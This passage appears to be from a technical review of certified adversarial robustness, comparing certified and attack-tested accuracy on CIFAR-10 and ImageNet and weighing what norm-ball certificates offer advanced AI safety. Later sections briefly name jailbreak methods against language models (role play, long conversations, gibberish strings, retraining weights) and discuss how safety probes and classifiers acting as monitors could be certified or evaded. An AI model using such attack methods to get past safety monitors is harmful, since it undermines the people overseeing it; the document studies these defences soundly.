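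On ImageNet at r = 0.14 (about 36/255), full smoothing certified 56.1% of images using 2,000 forward passes per image. The proxy reached 48.5% with 51 passes, 50 of them to choose the label. By the paper's measure, it falsely approved 2.3% of all images. The largest LipNeXt certifies 41.2% with a single pass. At r = 0.5, the proxy fell to 28.0% and full smoothing to 47.6%.

These percentages describe different guarantees. LipNeXt's certificate holds for every approved image, and a smoothing certificate holds for each image with high probability. The proxy limits only the average rate of false approvals, and Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can be higher for some classes or kinds of input. An attacker who chooses which images to submit could concentrate on those. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy where occasional errors are tolerable, such as in auditing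 large datasets, or as a first check that passes rejected inputs on to the full certificate.

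## Why certified accuracy lags accuracy under attack

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best adversarially trained networks still classify about three quarters of the test images correctly under attack, while the best deterministic certificates cover about 40%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 73.7% against AutoAttack in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and Brau and colleagues still gave this as the record in October 2026. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists 75.3% from the public leaderboard RobustBench, for a network of the same architecture with MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. SortNet certifies 40.4% at this radius, 35 points below the RobustBench figure and 13 points below the 53.4% average of the 98 networks in this category of the leaderboard.

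The gap is also large in the ℓ2 norm. The 20 networks on RobustBench average 76.4% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.5. Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report results only up to a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, where the best LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% of images. It cannot certify more at the larger radius of 0.5, so it trails the average of the adversarially trained RobustBench networks by at least 20 points.

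Much of the ℓ∞ gap comes from lower accuracy on clean images. SortNet classifies 54.8% of them correctly, compared with 93.6% for the record network. Even if SortNet could certify every image it gets right, its certified accuracy would still be 20 points below the record network's accuracy under attack.

### Unproved robustness and missing robustness

A better verifier could raise a certifiable network's certified accuracy by at most the share of images that the network classifies correctly under attack but the current verifier cannot certify.

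Melis and colleagues report the necessary figures for AD-CERT's student networks and their adversarially trained teachers. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and its last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

| Task and radius | Teacher under AutoAttack | Student under AutoAttack | Student certified | Student undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97 | 98.55 | 98.53 | 0.02 |
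| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83 | 94.64 | 93.98 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16 | 31.14 | 28.19 | 2.95 |

At 8/255, a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points to the student's certified accuracy. The distance from the student's 35.8% to the record of 75.3% therefore splits as follows:

- 33.3 points separate the record network from the teacher.
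- 5.3 points separate the teacher from the student.
- At most 0.9 points are robustness that the student has but the verifier could not prove.

The middle figure depends on how well the adversarially trained network was tuned. In CTBENCH, networks with the same seven-layer architecture were equally accurate under attack at 8/255 whether they were trained adversarially or with MTL-IBP. In Melis and colleagues' experiments, however, the interval bounds seem to cause the loss of accuracy. Without the IBP term in its training, the student reached 41.6% accuracy under attack, less than a percentage point below the teacher used in that test.

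Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on ten images for each teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified none of the images. Ten images per teacher is a very small test. At 8/255 the teacher resists AutoAttack on only 42% of images, so we would expect only about four of the ten to be robust. Even a verifier that could certify 10% of all test images would certify none out of ten about a third of the time. The combined result for the five teachers is more convincing, because the verifier certified none of 50 images, about 34 of which should have survived an attack.

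For such a network, the verifier is the main obstacle. A verifier that could handle the record network might close most of the gap without new training, if the network is as robust as it appears. But today's verifiers already fail on the much smaller teacher. For networks trained to be certifiable, a better verifier would add almost nothing to certified accuracy at 8/255 and perhaps three points at the smaller radii.

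### What went into the record network

The largest part of the gap is between two adversarially trained networks, neither of which has useful certificates. The teacher has about 17 million parameters and learned from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network has more than 300 million parameters and learned from the same images plus 300 million different generated ones, some of them used more than once. Its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

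They chose this configuration by measuring how robustness depends on scale. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million images from generators of different quality. The loss under attack followed a formula like those used for language models:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are fitted constants. Poorer generated images raise both B and E.

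According to the fit, network size and data should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. By this standard, the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point more than the larger network.

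Size, data and compute therefore probably explain most of the 33-point gap between the teacher and the record, but no experiment isolates their effects. The record network also has residual connections, a different robust loss and weight averaging, and MeanSparse adds the last point or two.

Certifiable networks might gain less than adversarially trained ones from larger models and generated data. Extra width and depth have done little for IBP, and generated images have added only eight or nine points for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. Requiring a small network to be easy to bound seems to lower its robustness at 8/255 by only a few points. The requirement may matter more because it prevents the gains from scale and data that raised adversarial training's accuracy under attack from about 42% to 75%.

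In principle, enough data would solve the problem. Prach and Lampert proved this for ℓ∞ changes, assuming that some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust at radius δ. The proof divides the space of d-dimensional inputs into cells of width δ. With 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ training examples, a new input almost always shares a cell with one of them. That example has the right label and lies within δ of the input, while every input of another class is at least 2δ away. After a change of up to δ/2, the nearest example still has the right label, so a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches 99% robust accuracy at that radius. Reaching this accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 would require about 10³⁷⁰⁰ images by this formula. This is a worst-case figure, and real images have far more structure than the proof assumes.

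### A ceiling below 100%

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics cards.

They suspected that some attacked images no longer show what their label says, so three team members and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose its original label, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong prediction. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

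If people also recognised all the images that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. This agreement is suggestive, but the data come from three people who knew the purpose of the study. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the result does not show how accurate people would be on images designed to fool humans.

The same limit applies to certified accuracy. If a change of 8/255 can turn a picture of a horse into what people see as another animal, a network certified at that radius on the original must also classify the altered picture as a horse. A certified accuracy of 100% at this radius would therefore be undesirable by human standards.

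Overlap between classes also limits certified accuracy. When inputs with different labels lie close together, no classifier can be both correct and stable on all of them. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives an upper bound on certified accuracy from this overlap. In one example, a small network with certified training reached 84.2%, about 1.5 points below its bound.

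Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is stuck near 40%, and neither the distance between classes nor the robustness that networks can achieve explains why. Images with different labels are separated by more than six times the perturbation radius of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and adversarially trained networks seem to be robust on nearly twice as many images as anyone can certify.

### What the bounds can express

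Another possible explanation is that accurate classifiers cannot have tight bounds. The answer depends on how a network computes its function, as a simple example shows. To limit x to the range from 0 to 1, a network can compute either of these:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)
1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

Both formulas return 1 for every x between 2 and 3. For the first, IBP subtracts the interval [1, 2] from [2, 3] and returns [0, 2]. For the second, the inner ReLU gives [2, 3], so the outer one receives only negative values and returns 0, and IBP gives exactly 1.

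Baader and colleagues generalised this in 2020, according to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023). For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that the network's interval bounds on every box are within that tolerance of the function's true range. The theorem applies to the record network's score differences, so another network could approximate them arbitrarily closely and let IBP certify every image on which the record network is robust by more than the tolerance.

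So interval bounds do not, in principle, force a network to be inaccurate. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a network is of practical size or that gradient descent can find it. In 2022, Wang and colleagues gave a more efficient construction and the first results on how hard it is to construct these networks.

Exact bounds are harder to achieve than nearly exact ones. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but on the input interval [−1, 1], IBP adds [0, 1] to [0, 1] and returns [0, 2] instead of [0, 1]. Mirman and colleagues proved in 2022 that no ReLU network computing |x| gets exact bounds from IBP on every input interval. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which allows a small error. A certificate also needs only a positive lower bound on the correct class's lead over the other classes, so the result has little direct bearing on accuracy in practice.

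Linear relaxations can bound |x| exactly, but they fail on the larger of two numbers, which a ReLU network can compute as

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

A ReLU network can compute the maximum of x and y as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the tightest straight line above the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, although the maximum never exceeds 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network that computes the maximum gets exact bounds on every box of inputs if the relaxation treats each neuron separately.

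The maximum of two inputs is still easy to bound without ReLUs, because its largest possible value is the larger of the inputs' two upper limits. Networks with sorting or maximum units can compute this bound directly, so the theorem does not apply to SortNet. For ReLU networks, the theorem again rules out only exact bounds.

Relaxations can also treat several neurons together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, showed that even the tightest possible relaxation of each whole layer can fail. In their example, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes

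u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
output = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

The second part of the network builds the absolute values from more ReLUs. If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. If either is zero, the output is also at least 1. But the network can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2), and any convex region that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time cannot rule out this midpoint, so its lower bound is at most 0 instead of 1.

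Mao and colleagues proved that in other networks this error can be arbitrarily large, and that handling any fixed number of layers together does not remove the problem. They also found two ways to avoid it, either adding ReLUs that leave the network's function unchanged but give the relaxation more information, or splitting the input region. In the example, splitting at x₂ = 0 raises the best layer-by-layer bound to 2/3 on each half, which proves that the output stays positive.

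Branch-and-bound verifiers split the problem, so this theorem does not limit what they can prove given enough time. The theorem helps explain why a single relaxation may fail on a robust network, but it cannot explain the AD-CERT student's low certified accuracy at 8/255, where a complete verifier left less than one percentage point undecided.

### Whether the attacks are too weak

The gap would be smaller than it looks if better attacks could break the record networks. Better attacks have disproved some past claims of robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) adapted standard techniques to a defence that had resisted several leading attacks, and cut its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255.

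That defence used randomness and combined several predictions, which hid the gradients that attacks need. The leading adversarially trained networks do not depend on this, and different attacks give similar results on them. Bartoldson and colleagues note that 40 steps of PGD with a suitable loss usually give accuracies only about one point higher than those from AutoAttack, which combines four attacks.

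The AD-CERT student's true robust accuracy at 8/255 must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, so AutoAttack's estimate for this network is at most 0.85 points too high. But training with interval bounds may make a network easier to attack reliably, so AutoAttack could be less accurate on the record networks.

Errors can also go in the other direction. An earlier version of the report by Zhang and colleagues overstated the damage because a bug let the attack make changes ten times larger than allowed.

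To bring the record down to SortNet's 40.4%, a new attack would have to break almost half of the images that withstand current attacks. Nothing in the results for adversarially trained networks suggests an error that large, but nobody can rule it out until a verifier can handle these networks.

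## What norm-ball certificates offer to the safety of advanced AI

Even if a verifier could prove all the robustness that the record networks appear to have, each proof would show only that, for one input, no change of size at most ε in the chosen norm alters the output. It would not show whether the output is right, what a larger or different kind of change would do, or what a long series of outputs leads to. It would also show nothing about a system's goals, since a policy that picks the same harmful action everywhere in the ball can be certified too.

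### Inputs that an attacker has already changed

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, although papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An adversarial example can therefore have a certificate too.

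The force of this objection depends on whether the defender knows how far the attacker can move an image. Suppose a network mislabels a received image and certifies that label at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. If the attacker moved the image by less than 0.3, the certificate also covers the original, as with voting defences against patches, so the network would have given the original the same wrong label. If the attacker moved it by 0.5, the network may have labelled the original correctly. The certificate helps only if the defender knows the attacker's limit, because otherwise the defender can't rule out the second case.

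Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker who sees them, by showing where not to search. They worry most about "security theater", in which people may hear the word "guarantee" and drop other precautions. They consider the argument that partial protection is better than none, but think false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. They support this with an analogy to privacy guarantees and give no evidence of how people use certificates.

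### Attackers who ignore the ball

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to keep an altered input indistinguishable from the original. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop or refilm it, as long as viewers still enjoy it. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. A thief can show a stolen phone's face recognition system anything at all, and someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

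They also tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Changing only background pixels reduced its accuracy to 0% but left the digits readable. When they drew random lines across an image, the network misclassified it after a median of six attempts. The network had no certificates, but a certificate at radius 0.3 would not have covered these larger changes.

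The simplest attack in the paper is to submit unmodified inputs until the network gets one wrong. Certified training often makes this easier. For example, SortNet trained for radius 8/255 misclassifies about five times as many unmodified CIFAR-10 images as an ordinary network.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought that it also matters how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, and that designers should weigh clean accuracy against robustness by estimating how often attackers will be present. On CIFAR-10, if attacks always fool the ordinary network, the certified network trained with MTL-IBP classifies more inputs correctly once attacks make up 15% of them at 2/255, or 51% at 8/255. At 8/255, however, an adversarially trained network is the better choice against known attacks, so the certified network's remaining advantage is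 that no new attack within the radius can lower its certified accuracy.

### Why harmful text has no norm ball

The correct label for an image depends on the image, so limiting an attack to a small radius is a rough way to ensure that a picture of a cat still shows a cat afterwards. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rule against harmful output has to hold for every input, so there is no natural starting point from which to measure a change. Attackers can use role play, long conversations or strings of gibberish, and those who have the model's weights can retrain it.

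The output is just as hard to specify. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. Actions are also hard to classify. Deleting a file may be what the user wanted or a serious mistake, and the distance between two inputs does not distinguish these cases.

Certificates also exist for text. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies that a text classifier's label stays the same if an attacker replaces up to a certain number of words. Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz method that needs one forward pass and also covers insertions and deletions. Such guarantees could stop a spammer who alters a few words to get past a filter, but they do little against someone who can write a new prompt. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), one public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on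 production models from seven companies.

### Components with stated input ranges

The case for certificates is stronger when engineers can specify which inputs a component may receive and what it should do with them. For example, a neural controller's guarantee can cover a whole region of states instead of a small ball around each test input.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V. This function resembles a measure of energy: it is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. The verifier has to prove that, for every state x in a chosen box with V(x) < ρ,

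V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x), and the next state is also in the box

where ρ and κ are positive constants. The next state then satisfies the same condition, so the argument repeats at every later step. If κ is 0.1, V falls below a thousandth of its initial value within 66 steps. A proof about single steps thus guarantees that the system approaches its target, which action certificates for reinforcement learning policies do not.

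A bound over the whole box would be far too loose, so training splits it into smaller boxes and keeps splitting the ones it cannot yet verify. For a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. A complete verifier then finished the proof in 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the best earlier controller. The certified region was also 16 times larger.

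The region is still small for the drone, which has six state variables. It fills 1% of the box, compared with about 88% for a pendulum with two state variables. Part of this decline comes from measuring volume, since a region half as wide as the box in all six directions would fill only 1.6% of it. When the controller has to estimate the drone's state from sensor readings, the problem has eight variables, the region fills about 0.1% of the box, and the verifier has to examine 2.7 billion subproblems. The proof also assumes that the equations of motion are known exactly. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) pursues similar guarantees for continuous-time systems.

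Aircraft collision avoidance has a complete table of right answers, which image classification lacks. The table is too large for current avionics, so engineers compress it into a neural network. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, check the network's answers against every entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a second, smaller table. In flight, the system checks that table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Their best networks reproduce at least 97% of the original table's entries, and the combined system gives the right answer for every entry.

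This guarantees correctness as well as stability, but only at the grid points in the table. An earlier version verified continuous boxes of states with DeepPoly and complete solvers, though only for fixed speeds and a single time setting. The new study also uses simplified systems, and the tables for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger.

For cameras, the useful input range is often physical, such as a range of positions and angles. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) bounds each pixel's value as a function of these, much as DeepG does for rotations. An engineer can compare the certified range of angles with how the camera is mounted. The method works for mostly flat scenes such as road signs and runways. It exposed weaknesses to camera motion in several standard benchmark networks and in a runway classifier.

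Regulators have taken an interest in such proofs. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study by the European aviation regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, examined how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning systems. Cofer (2023) reports that Collins proposed using formal methods to meet some certification objectives, and that the test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of equipment.

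Brau and colleagues also argue more broadly for Lipschitz control. Some simulations of audio circuits apply a network repeatedly until the result settles. If the whole step has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, ten repetitions shrink any initial error about a thousandfold. In private training, a bound on how strongly the output depends on the weights limits each example's influence, and so determines how much noise is needed to hide it. These guarantees are useful for engineering, but they do not constrain what a system is used for. For example, a certified controller can keep a drone stable while a general-purpose planner sends it somewhere dangerous.

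### Classifiers on a model's activations

One might therefore certify a small safety component inside a large model, such as a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on the model's internal activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) uses probes on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to detect dangerous exchanges. Adding a probe to a small separate classifier made the system more robust than that classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute. The paper measures robustness by how often attacks succeeded and does not certify it.

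The probe is easy to certify against changes to the activations because it is a linear classifier. But an attacker changes the text, so a guarantee also needs a bound on how far those changes can move the activations. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant that would provide this bound.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by verifying only the last layer. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, recorded each one's last hidden state for 10,000 toxic prompts, and drew boxes around these points. The final score rises with a weighted sum of the activations, so interval arithmetic gives its exact minimum over a box. If that minimum is above the threshold for "toxic", the whole box is certified.

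The proof failed for every box. Failure was inevitable for the boxes that enclosed all the prompts, because some of those prompts already scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. The result therefore mostly reflects ordinary mistakes. Even a successful proof would have had limited reach, because the single box for Llama, when drawn from 9,900 prompts, contained only 23% of new toxic prompts.

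They also fitted Gaussian distributions to the activations and calculated how much of each distribution scored above the threshold: 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its share to 100% but cut its accuracy from 90% to 70.5%. These figures apply to prompts drawn at random from the fitted distribution, not to prompts chosen by an attacker. Kezins and colleagues describe their work as the first formal safety analysis of such classifiers and leave the rest of the transformer as an open problem.

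Training only the probe may not be enough. In all twelve short-answer settings in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), adversarial training made confidence probes more robust to image changes of 8/255 only by making them less informative. The probe cannot alter the activations it takes as input, so it can only ignore the directions that the attack exploits. Ordinary numerical noise is less of a problem. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found that the noise did not harm them on a fixed prompt, though it could change the text the model generated next and therefore the probe's output.

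### The distance to general-purpose models

Even the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies fewer than half of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, and within that radius an attacker can shift one value by 36 brightness levels, or every value by less than a tenth of a level. LipNeXt assigns each image one of 1,000 labels, whereas a general-purpose model receives long texts, images and the results of tool calls, and produces open-ended text and actions.

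Larger certified networks would not close this gap by themselves, because proofs about harm also need a precise description of the allowed inputs and forbidden outputs. For now, the sceptics are right about general-purpose models, and the advocates have a good case for narrow components. The techniques may be more useful than the norm balls. Verifying the drone controller involves the same kind of bounds and branch and bound as certifying image classifiers, but the property being verified is one that engineers want for its own sake.

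### Evidence that would change the assessment

Gilmer and colleagues would take small perturbations more seriously if someone identified a real system whose attackers are limited to them. Cullen and colleagues ask for tests on realistic data, fair comparisons of computing requirements, certificates that cover several threat models, and code that outsiders can audit. For advanced AI, a more important result would be a proof that covers every step from the text a monitor reads to its verdict, and holds for a class of attacks that people actually use. Evidence that certified training also protects against changes outside the norm ball would help, since the results on corrupted images are mixed.

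The case for certified components would weaken if their lower accuracy made them fail more often in use than uncertified ones, or if verified controllers remained limited to about eight state variables despite more compute. Errors in certification software, such as those in GloRo's reference code, would be evidence against particular products rather than the approach, unless auditors kept finding them in mature tools.
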